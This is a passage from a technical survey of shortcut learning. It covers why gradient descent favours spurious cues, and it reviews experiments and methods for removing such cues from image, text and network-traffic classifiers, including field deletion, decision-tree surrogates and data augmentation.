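Real images have no single perfect core feature for a model to weigh against the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues found that when they trained linear classifiers on features of digits and photographs, fitting more images required larger weights. They did not prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more unusual images. A rule that relies only on the animal's shape has to classify every oddly posed cow correctly. If the model uses the background to classify most cows, it needs the shape only for the few cows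 on sand, which takes much smaller weights.

The max-margin solution therefore combines the two. As the minority shrinks, the shortcut's contribution to the margin approaches 1, the full margin required. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin from about 1 to about −1, so the model misclassifies the example.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), the core feature is noisy, so a model that fits every training example has to memorise some of them whichever feature it uses. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the minority examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example where noise hides the right answer, and the number of those grows with the size of the whole dataset. When the minority is small and the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature, using the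 shortcut requires less memorisation and therefore smaller weights.

Sagawa and colleagues tested how this depends on network size by training image networks of increasing width on CelebA. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group in the test set. The largest networks fitted every training image and had better average accuracy, but they misclassified more than 60% of the worst group. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data. In an artificial dataset with the same pattern, replacing the shortcut with noise removed the disadvantage of large models.

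In these comparisons, the researchers gave the minority groups extra weight in the loss. This forced small models to find a rule that worked for those groups, while large models could memorise their examples instead. With ordinary ERM, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, so the comparisons do not show that small networks avoid shortcuts without the extra weighting.

### A network that learns XOR too late

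Most of these proofs concern linear models or very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that learns its own features. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and gradient descent trains both layers together. Each step uses new examples, so memorising old ones does not help.

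Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR (exclusive or) of the first two numbers, so it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither of the two predicts the label by itself. The third number is the shortcut. It matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, so λ corresponds to 1 − p in the two-weight model. The other d − 3 numbers are noise.

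Training goes through three phases. In the very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so the two reinforce each other. In the second, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a percentage of their size at each step, but the additional constant push they receive is about √d times smaller, so they fall far behind. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the shortcut almost entirely.

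The third phase takes up most of the training. The shortcut now gives majority examples a large average margin, γ, which slows the growth of the shortcut weights. The margin also multiplies the growth rate of the XOR weights by roughly e^(−γ), so the network learns XOR more slowly as the margin increases.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, with high probability, the network's accuracy is then at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority examples and at most d^(−C) on minority examples, where C is a large constant. For large d, these are close to 100% and 0%. By then the network has seen at least roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The theorem only describes the network after a certain number of steps, so it doesn't rule out that the network would learn XOR later.

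The theorem also assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/ln d, so the minority's share of the data must shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. This assumption matters only in the third phase, where it ensures that the shortcut weights keep growing until the end of the period the theorem covers. With a constant λ, they would stop growing once the margin reached ln((1 − λ)/λ), the level at which the shortcut settles in the two-weight model.

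For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation, which they describe as preliminary evidence. The simulated networks had 10 hidden units and 100-dimensional inputs. When the minority was large enough, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several units learned XOR after about 500 steps. The network could eventually classify both groups correctly, but the shortcut never disappeared completely, because some units used XOR while others still used the shortcut.

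The calculation follows a single hidden unit that has already learned the shortcut. If its XOR weights start at size s, they overtake the shortcut weight after a time of about

ln(√γ* / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*), where γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

Learning time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With s = 0.01, it is about 18 for a shortcut that fails 5% of the time and about 400 for one that fails 0.1% of the time. The factor λ(1 − λ) also reduces the core gradient in the two-weight model. The calculation ignores how the growing XOR weights change the margins, and nobody has yet proved the result for a whole network.

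If a network learns the shortcut first, its mistakes early in training should fall mainly on minority examples, and some remedies depend on this.

### When a strong shortcut helps

Chou and Hoang (2026) report experiments in *When Data Imbalance Helps* in which a stronger shortcut made the core rule easier to learn. They gave small transformers lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the two agreed in the training data and trained 30 copies of each model from different random starting points. A copy counted as successful if, at any recorded point, it correctly classified all 2,048 test lists, on which the shortcut was always wrong.

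| Model | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The one-layer models mostly kept using the shortcut when it was strong, as the theory of starvation would predict. The two-layer models also learned the shortcut first, and their accuracy on the test lists fell almost to zero. Many then learned the sum, some after a few hundred passes through the data and others after more than 10,000.

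Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. Once a network has learned the shortcut, majority examples have almost no loss and therefore almost no gradient. Minority examples still have large gradients, which could help a sufficiently capable network reorganise around the core rule. The two-weight model supports part of this. When the shortcut settles, the gradient on its weight is zero, so all the remaining gradient acts on the core feature, though it is smaller than at the start.

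The measurements do not show that the minority's larger gradients caused the change. With a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, the average minority gradient in the one-layer, one-head models was 8.8 times the average majority gradient, and the two pointed in almost opposite directions. Any model whose training has stalled will have this pattern, because its total gradient is zero. A minority with a ninth as many examples then needs an average gradient nine times as large to cancel the majority's. At 70%, the ratio needed is 2.3, and the researchers measured 2.4. In the two-layer, two-head models the ratio averaged 16.8 at 90%, but that was measured at the end of training, after most of them had learned the sum. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is only correlational.

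The task itself may provide a simpler explanation. In balanced data, no single number gives any information about whether the sum is odd or even, so learning part of the rule does not improve a network's predictions. Paren's parity tasks were hard for the same reason. When the largest number predicts the label, representing numbers as odd or even improves predictions, and the network also needs that representation for the sum. The shortcut would then help by teaching part of the core rule. That would not apply to cows and grass, since learning to detect grass is of little use for recognising a cow's shape.

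A second set of tasks, in which the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, is consistent with either explanation. When the shortcut was the remainder of the first number, 90% of the two-layer, two-head models succeeded if the shortcut was right half the time, and 93% succeeded if it was right only 15% of the time. None succeeded when it was right 33% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A shortcut that is usually wrong also provides information, because it makes one answer less likely. Extra layers did not always help. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, the best result was 50% for a one-layer model and 27% for a two-layer model.

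With stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models learned the sum at the 90% setting. But 15 of those 21 later returned almost entirely to the shortcut.

These results are compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which concerns a minority whose share approaches zero. Chou and Hoang kept the minority at 10% or more in the odd-or-even tasks. In the two-weight model, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time leaves 36% of the core gradient, so starvation is mild. Chou and Hoang also trained for up to 15,000 passes with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean slow learning. Repeating the experiment with shortcuts that are right 99% or 99.9% of the time would be useful.

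### Steepest and shortest paths

Each step of gradient descent follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest at that point. It is therefore more accurate to say that gradient descent takes the steepest path to a low loss than to say it takes the shortest, which is a common explanation of shortcut learning. In the two-weight model, a single step along the core weight would classify every example correctly. Gradient descent instead moves nine times as far along the shortcut weight as along the core weight in its first step, and then takes thousands of steps to undo part of that movement.

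The steepest direction depends on how the features are scaled. If an engineer divides the shortcut by 10 so that both features have size 1, the initial rates for p = 0.95 become 0.45 for the shortcut weight and 0.5 for the core weight, so the core weight grows faster from the start. This rescaling changes the shortcut's availability but not the rules the model can represent.

Steepest descent often leads to a simple function because simple features tend to reduce the loss early. A linear shortcut, for example, tends to reduce it earlier than XOR does. But steepest descent can also lead to a function that is not the simplest available. Puli and colleagues' model combined the shortcut with hundreds of small weights on noise, a rule that takes much longer to describe than the core feature alone.

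In Soudry and colleagues' theorem, the end point of training is the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The shortest vector need not be the simplest rule, because many small weights can make a shorter vector than one large weight. A network also may not reach that end point in the time available. Chou and Hoang's two-layer, two-head models never learned the sum directly from balanced data in 15,000 passes, but most of them learned it when a strong shortcut came first.

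## Finding the input fields a model relies on and deleting them

The simplest way to stop a model from using a shortcut is to delete it from the input. For network traffic, this can be as easy as removing a column from a table, if someone knows which column to remove. Researchers look for that column in the trained model, in the training data, or in the model's errors on traffic from another time or place. The training data alone cannot identify it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) points out that two different causal processes can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. An engineer therefore needs expert knowledge or data from a second environment.

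### Copying a network with a decision tree

Many explanation methods give each field an importance score. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one field's values across the examples and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Such a score shows that the model uses a field, but not whether the field will be useful in other settings. In Cherepanov and colleagues' experience, a list of influential bytes means little until a network expert works out which protocol fields the bytes belong to.

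*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, which produces a readable copy of the whole model. The copy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about individual fields, such as whether a port number is above 22. Trustee first runs the model on the training examples and records its predictions. It then trains a tree on a sample of these examples (30% is the suggested starting point), using the model's predictions in place of the true labels. Where the tree and the model disagree on held-out examples, Trustee adds those examples to the data again and trains another tree.

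After about 50 rounds, Trustee keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the one that most closely matches the model's answers. It then cuts this tree down to the ten or so branches that handle the most examples. It repeats the whole procedure about ten times and outputs the tree that agrees most with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee on a convolutional network that distinguished VPN traffic from ordinary traffic in the ISCX dataset. The network's input was the first 784 bytes of each session. A decision tree with three questions, about bytes 43, 47 and 49, reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data. These bytes differed because of a recording difference that had nothing to do with VPNs. The recordings of ordinary traffic all contained Ethernet headers, while about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so the same field appeared at different byte positions.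 Byte 49 was usually the protocol number in VPN traffic, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In ordinary traffic it was part of a machine's hardware address and usually larger than 17.

The researchers then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree would have misclassified all of these samples, but the network did as well as before. Its score fell only when they altered much longer stretches of bytes.

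| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network could evidently recognise the two recording formats from many different bytes. These bytes all led to the same answers on the original data, so the tree could match the network perfectly without using the same rule. Trustee correctly revealed a shortcut, but deleting the three bytes would not have removed it.

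A random forest that detected attacks showed a similar problem. Its tree identified Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server send back part of its memory, by the size of the server's largest packet. This seems reasonable because the attack produces oversized replies, but the recorded attacks had also kept their connections open for a long time. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with similar packet sizes and closed each connection after the reply. The forest missed all of them. The tree's packet-size test would presumably have caught them, so the forest must have relied on other features too.

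Deleting fields repeatedly may not help either. Another attack detector, nPrintML, treats each bit of the packet headers as a separate feature, for a total of 4,480. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field (TTL), because the attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and then other prominent ones, retraining the model each time, until only bits from the TCP options remained. The retrained model still achieved an F1 of 0.990 on the same dataset. On real traffic from a university campus, the original model's F1 averaged 0.282, and it detected none of the denial-of-service attacks.

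When a dataset contains this many shortcuts, collecting better data may be the only solution. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes how researchers used Trustee over three rounds of data collection. They traced one TTL shortcut to the layout of the campus network, which gave nearly all the harmless traffic the same TTL. They then found that models relied on the initial TCP window size, apparently another shortcut. After the last round, they still could not guarantee that no shortcuts remained.

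### Ranking fields by what they reveal about the label

BiasSeeker, the tool from *Bias in the Shadows*, examines the data before anyone trains a model. It starts from the mutual information between a field X and the label Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ],

where the sum covers every combination of a field value x and a label y. The result is zero if the field and the label are independent. For two equally common labels and a cue that is right 95% of the time, it is about 0.714 bits out of a possible 1.

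Mutual information overrates fields with many values. If a field contains a different random number in every packet, each number occurs with only one label, so the field seems to determine the label completely. BiasSeeker corrects for this with adjusted mutual information (AMI),

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I]).

Here E[I] is the mutual information expected after randomly shuffling the labels, and H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. The random numbers have as much mutual information with shuffled labels as with the real ones, so their AMI is zero. A field whose values match the labels one to one has an AMI of 1.

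However, the formula can underrate flow identifiers. In the 120-website dataset, a field with one unique value per flow would determine the website exactly. Yet its AMI would be below 0.45 if the websites were equally common and the flows equally long, because specifying one of the 46,372 flows takes about 15.5 bits and specifying one of 120 websites takes only 6.9. BiasSeeker groups the values of some numerical fields first, which may reduce the problem.

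A person then has to judge the highest-ranked fields. *Bias in the Shadows* treats a field as a potential shortcut if it has a high AMI, has no clear connection to the task and behaves differently across environments. It sorts these potential shortcuts into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | Addresses, ports, server name | They may directly reveal how researchers assigned the labels |
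| Relative artefacts | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, timestamps | Their absolute values depend on the host or session, but differences between packets can be useful |
| Task-agnostic fields | Window size, checksums, time-to-live | They have little to do with the application and may depend on the network |

Replacing sequence numbers with the differences between them can preserve useful information, because those differences reflect packet length. Window size is harder to handle because its distribution can change with network conditions. The BiasSeeker study compared a fast, stable network with a slow one that lost packets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 2.36 for window size but only 0.06 for TCP length.

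The suspected fields were tested by setting them to zero, replacing them with differences between packets, or randomising them. The table shows how zeroing them affected the accuracy of NetMamba, one of the pre-trained traffic models.

| Dataset | All fields | No addresses or ports | No server name | No sequence or acknowledgement numbers | No window size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021, apps | 94.7% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 92.8% |
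| 18 of the 120 websites | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| ISCX VPN-nonVPN | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| SurfsharkVPN, apps | 96.2% | 94.1% | 97.8% | 85.7% | 96.0% |
| USTC-TFC2016, malware | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Ransomware | 39.1% | 28.7% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 40.6% |

Zeroing or randomising addresses and ports lowered accuracy on every dataset, for both NetMamba and a decision tree. Masking other fields had mixed effects and sometimes raised accuracy. Some of the small changes are probably noise. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, note that the 120-website dataset lacks the opening message in which a browser sends the server name. Deleting that name should therefore have no effect, but NetMamba's accuracy fell by 0.3 points and the decision tree's by 0.5. The ransomware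 tests used only about 500 flows per run, so gains of one or two points there mean little.

The larger problem is that the training and test flows came from the same datasets, so deleting either a shortcut or a core feature lowers accuracy. The results show which fields the models relied on, but not which ones would fail on another network. The developers also used a per-flow split, which had already removed much of the advantage of sequence numbers.

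Ranking fields one at a time can also miss a shortcut, because two fields can together determine the label even when each has zero mutual information with it. This happens with XOR, where the label depends on whether two fields differ, if all four combinations are equally common. *Bias in the Shadows* argues that any field a model uses as a shortcut must itself share information with the label, but XOR is a counterexample. In Marty and colleagues' experiment, colour was similarly useless by itself but revealed the label in combination with the environment.

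BiasSeeker could check combinations of fields, but 100 fields form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Permutation importance can detect both XOR fields without checking combinations. If a model has learned the XOR rule, shuffling either field alone lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%.

### Deleting fields that fail in a second environment

Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, automate the decision about which fields to delete. (The team overlaps with the one that re-tested ET-BERT.) Their method needs a large training set and a small labelled verification set from another time or network. A third collection, the check set, stays aside for the final test. The algorithm works as follows:

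1. Train a model on the training set and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
2. Rank the fields by their importance to the model and select the top five.
3. Delete one of the five, retrain the model and measure its accuracy on the verification set. Restore the field and do the same for the other four.
4. Permanently delete the field whose removal gave the highest accuracy.
5. Retrain the model and repeat from step 2 until no fields remain.
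6. Choose the version with the highest verification accuracy and test it on the check set.

ShortcutCatcher's candidates for removal are the fields a model uses most, whereas ordinary feature selection usually removes fields the model ignores. The method requires a lot of retraining, but a full run of 86 rounds took only about two and a half hours.

Zhao and colleagues tested a random forest on several datasets, including one of VPN traffic from six kinds of service and another, App-Time, of traffic from 27 Android apps. The table gives macro F1 scores as percentages.

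| Dataset and change in conditions | Training conditions | New conditions | New conditions after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN, later traffic | 88.0 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| VPN, later traffic and new network | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| App-Time, later traffic | 75.6 | 55.8 | 59.3 |
| App-Time, later traffic and new network | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| 120 websites, later traffic | 72.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| 120 websites, later traffic and new network | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

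The scores for training conditions differ within each dataset because the researchers split the training data randomly in the first case and by time in the second.

The model's score on VPN traffic fell from 88.0 to 11.0, below the roughly 17 expected from guessing. Deleting fields, especially time-related ones, raised it to 43.7. This is a large improvement, but the dataset is tiny, with 840 flows for training and 240 in the check set. A small neural network gained nothing from the method on the same dataset with a new network.

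For the 120 websites, deletion did not help with later traffic, because the server addresses were still useful, but it more than doubled the score when the addresses changed. ShortcutCatcher therefore defines a shortcut by the conditions in the verification set, which is sensible if those conditions resemble the intended use. Deleting addresses unnecessarily can hurt performance. When Liu and colleagues masked addresses, ports and protocol on this dataset, ET-BERT's macro F1 for whole flows fell from 85.2% to 60.0%, even with a per-flow split.

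The new network was partly synthetic. Zhao and colleagues replaced the IP addresses with random ones, added random offsets to the timestamps and recalculated the checksums. They acknowledge that this test is somewhat circular, because they changed fields they already suspected. The test is also probably harsher than many real network changes, which would leave some servers at the same addresses. The scores of 17.3 and 26.5 on App-Time are therefore not reliable estimates of performance on a real new network.

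The method found a shortcut that nobody had reported. On App-Time, the first fields it deleted were two parts of the destination address, followed by three TCP checksums. The sender calculates each checksum from the packet's contents, so the value normally varies between packets. But many computers leave this calculation to the network card, which is called checksum offloading. Software that records outgoing packets on such a computer captures them before the card calculates the checksum, so it saves a placeholder.

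As a result, all packets in an App-Time flow had the same checksum, which made it an implicit flow identifier. The apps were also recorded one after another. Zhao and colleagues argue that ranges of identifiers and timestamps therefore corresponded to particular apps. Linux, on which Android is built, normally calculates the placeholder partly from the source and destination addresses, so a simpler explanation may be that the checksum helps identify the server even without the address fields.

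*Bias in the Shadows* had concluded that checksums depend mainly on a packet's contents and vary little with the environment. Correct checksums do behave this way, but knowing the protocol was not enough to tell how these checksums had been recorded. ShortcutCatcher's discovery was also partly luck, because the checksums changed in the new network only when the researchers recalculated them.

The method needs labelled data from the new setting, which is a practical limitation, although a little may be enough. On another dataset of 25 apps, the score after deletion averaged 27.1 with one verification flow per app, compared with 16.6 without deletion. The score after deletion had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across different choices of verification flows. The researchers did not compare deletion with simply adding the labelled flows to the training data, which would be a useful test.

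The search is also greedy, because at each step it deletes the single best field to remove and never restores it. Testing more candidates does not always help. On App-Time, considering three fields at a time gave a score of 30.9, compared with 26.5 for five and 25.6 for seven. Considering only one gave no improvement, because the algorithm had to delete the most important field even if it was a good one.

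Zhao and colleagues warn that the search can miss fields that act as a shortcut only in combination. An XOR shortcut should be fairly easy to break, because deleting either field destroys it. Duplicate fields are harder to remove. If two fields identify the same server, deleting one may not improve accuracy, because the model can still use the other. The algorithm might then delete several useful fields before it removes both identifiers.

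### What deletion leaves behind

In *From Ethernet to Wi-Fi*, Rau, Georgieva and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on simulated Ethernet traffic from eight applications and tested it on simulated Wi-Fi traffic. Deleting the field that distinguishes TCP from UDP did not change the classifier's accuracy on their Wi-Fi development data, because another field, the number of TCP flags, still revealed the protocol.

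Deleting a field that duplicates another in the training data can also do harm, because the two may differ in other data. Rau and colleagues removed the mean packet size because it was almost perfectly correlated with another measure of packet size in the Ethernet data. The classifier then misidentified all 540 samples of one type of high-speed Wi-Fi traffic. Restoring the field corrected the errors.

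Rebuilding some fields worked better than only deleting them. For example, the longest gap between packets was replaced with a measure of how much of the observation time it occupied. Reducing 29 fields to seven raised accuracy on a new Wi-Fi scenario from 88.4% to 99.9%. However, the fields were designed using labelled Wi-Fi data, and in that development data the classifier recognised only 39% of one application's samples, down from 93%.

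Deleting a genuine shortcut can make a model worse in some conditions. Suppose a linear model has to distinguish two equally common applications. In the training data, packet sizes indicate the right application 90% of the time, timestamps 95% and addresses 90%, and their errors are independent once the application is fixed. The three fields then contribute log-odds of about 2.2, 2.9 and 2.2. If only the timestamps mislead in a new recording, the total for the correct answer is 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.5, and the model is right. If an engineer has deleted the addresses, the total is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the model is wrong.

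Alavi derives this rule for a model with one core feature and several shortcuts. It helps explain the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which countering one shortcut increases the errors caused by another. Deleting the addresses still improves the worst case, where both the timestamps and the addresses are misleading, raising the total from −2.9 to −0.7. The engineer also has to delete the timestamps to make the model right in both cases.

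### Why deletion is harder with pixels and words

Deletion suits tables because each column means the same thing in every row. If the window size is always in one column, removing that column removes it from every example. Pixels have no fixed meaning, since the same position may show grass in one photograph and a cow's ear in the next. The VPN detector had a similar problem because it used raw bytes, and byte 49 could be either a protocol number or part of a hardware address. Separating the packets into named fields first would have avoided this.

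A program that removes a shortcut such as grass from photographs has to find it in each image. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) describes a "lens", a component that learns to find and repaint small visual cues. When the colour of a dot indicated the label in the training images, a network's accuracy on clean images fell from 75% to 28.5%. The lens restored nearly all the lost accuracy. But when the dot's position was the cue, changing its colour could not remove the shortcut.

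Other visual cues cover too much of the image to delete. In Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Covering those regions would also hide much of the lungs.

Deleting words causes a similar problem, because a cue can be part of the meaning. "Not" is a sign of contradiction in the inference datasets, but deleting it can reverse a sentence's meaning. The grammatical patterns in Shaib and colleagues' experiments do not depend on any single word, so there is no particular word to delete. In such cases it is usually more practical to change the cue than to remove it, for example by rewriting the sentence or giving the cow a different background.

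## Data augmentation that breaks the correlation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples. To counter a shortcut, an engineer changes the cue and keeps the label, for instance by replacing the grass behind a cow with sand. Once the cue is equally common with every label, relying on it no longer lowers the average loss, so the network has to use other features.

### How much editing is enough

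In the hypothetical dataset of 10,000 cows and camels, the background matches the animal in 9,500 photographs. Suppose an engineer adds one copy of each photograph, with grass or sand chosen at random. About 5,000 of the copies will match, so the background now matches in 14,500 of 20,000 photographs, or 72.5%. With k random copies of each photograph, the share is

0.5 + 0.45 / (k + 1),

which approaches 50% but never reaches it.

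| Training data | Background matches animal | Odds the background gives |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 95% | 19 to 1 |
| Originals and one random copy of each | 72.5% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Originals and nine random copies of each | 54.5% | 1.2 to 1 |
| Originals and one copy of each with the opposite background | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Every background replaced at random | 50% | 1 to 1 |

Even one random copy makes a large difference. A shape reading that is right 93% of the time gives odds of 13 to 1, so the animal is now a more reliable guide than the background when they disagree. In the two-weight model of gradient descent, the core feature would keep 80% of its starting gradient once the shortcut settles, compared with 19% before. But the background would still have some influence, so Alavi recommends editing every input.

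Breaking the correlation lowers accuracy on data where the correlation still holds. On photographs like the originals, accuracy falls from 95% when the model relies on the background to 93% when it relies on the shape.

### Packet fields

In network traffic, a program can overwrite a specific field with random values. Zhao and colleagues did this to the counters and timestamps that ET-BERT had used to recognise connections. The program should draw a new value for every packet, because if it adds one random offset to a whole flow, the packets still have similar numbers and a model can still match them. The program also has to recalculate the checksums, because an old checksum depends on the original address.

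Other fields can reveal the same information. *Shortcut in Generalization* varied the share of client addresses in the test set that also appeared in training. Raising that share from 0% to 100% increased accuracy by 32 to 33 points when the models had the identifying fields, and by about 8 points when those fields were masked, so the remaining data apparently still contained some information about the client.

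Random values also destroy the useful information in a sequence number. An engineer can keep that information by subtracting the flow's first sequence number from all the others. A number such as 2,841,329,280 then becomes 23,168, the number of bytes the server had already sent. Subtraction adds no examples, so it isn't strictly augmentation, but it also stops the random starting number from correlating with a label. It requires the start of the flow, which a classifier that receives single packets may not have. The new number can also identify an application if no other application sends very large files.

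*Bias in the Shadows* found that the absolute and relative numbers had similar adjusted mutual information with the label, and concluded that neither was a strong shortcut. This conclusion seems too reassuring, given how heavily ET-BERT relied on the absolute numbers.

### Repainted images and swapped backgrounds

A photograph doesn't store texture separately, so removing it means repainting the whole image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave each photograph the style of a random painting, which replaced the local textures but mostly preserved the outlines.

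The researchers tested the networks on 1,280 pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs chose the shape 22% of the time. The same architecture trained on the repainted images chose it 81% of the time, and people chose it 96% of the time. The researchers used a different style-transfer method for the test pictures than for the training images, so the network's familiarity with one method cannot fully explain the change.

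But the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both ordinary and repainted images raised it to 74.6%, and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%. That last step may have brought the texture shortcut back. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that a network trained only on repainted images preferred texture 79.7% of the time after fine-tuning on ordinary ones.

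Swapping backgrounds changes less of the image. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto backgrounds from random classes. A network trained on these composites was more accurate than one trained on the originals, by 17.3 points on random backgrounds and by 22.3 points when each object's background came from one particular wrong class. Given only a background, the network trained on composites was right about 15% of the time, close to the 11% expected from guessing.

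This network also did worse on the original photographs. Xiao and colleagues estimate that ordinary networks need the background to classify about 35% of those images correctly, so removing its information lowers accuracy. Automatic cut-outs can also leave rough edges or bits of the old scene. To separate the effect of these flaws from reliance on the background, Xiao and colleagues compared random backgrounds with pasted backgrounds from the correct class.

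### Text edits that change the label

Changing every irrelevant word in a text is hard, so *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) changes the label instead. Crowd workers turned negative film reviews into positive ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary edits. A worker might change a rating from 3 stars to 8 but had no reason to remove the word "horror". If 95% of the original reviews containing such a word share one label, only 5% of their rewritten copies have that label, which makes 50% overall.

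The table shows percentage accuracy for a simple linear classifier based on word frequencies and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, rewritten reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 rewritten | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
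| 19,000 originals and 1,700 rewritten | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

Training on the rewritten reviews alone doesn't work well, because they reverse the correlation instead of removing it. Adding them to 19,000 originals is less effective for the linear classifier, probably because a cue that matches the label in 95% of the originals would still match it in about 88% of the mixture.

Some of the improvement on rewritten reviews may come from familiarity with the workers' style, so the results on other sources are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five models on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, training on the mixed set gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of original reviews. BERT's accuracy on Yelp rose from 85.3% to 89.4%.

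They also edited premises and hypotheses from SNLI, the inference dataset in which the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. Three of the five versions of each pair had the same hypothesis but different labels. A classifier given only the hypothesis fell from 60.2% to 44.0% accuracy on the original test, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.7%. BERT, given both sentences, improved from 44.6% to 64.6% on edited premises but fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on the original pairs.

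Each rewritten review took about five minutes, and the whole project cost $10,778. Small edits also have limited variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger changes to reviews, and in some settings the results were more useful for training than people's edits.

### Edits by generative models

More recent systems automate much of the editing and sometimes the search for the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the word pairs most closely tied to one label in inference data. Language models then edit the premise until a different label applies, so that each word pair occurs with two conflicting labels. Several other models check the results. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into short factual statements, changes some of them, and has a language model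 write a new text from the changed set, which lets it target several biases at once.

For images, Alavi tested a system in which a vision-language model describes pictures that a network gets wrong or is unsure about, along with pictures it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences between the descriptions into guesses about the cue, and an image generator edits the pictures based on those guesses. The system keeps edits that change the network's scores more than irrelevant edits do. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Exact edits were possible only where Alavi could rebuild the images from separate objects and backgrounds.

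| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | 73.2 | – |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | 46.5 | – |
| CelebA | 44.8 | 42.8 | – |

The generated edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. If a cue agreed with the label in 95% of images and an engineer tried to reverse it in every image, these success rates would still leave it agreeing with the label in 56–82% of them. On CelebA, where the cue was gender, the automatic checks rejected the edits that would have helped.

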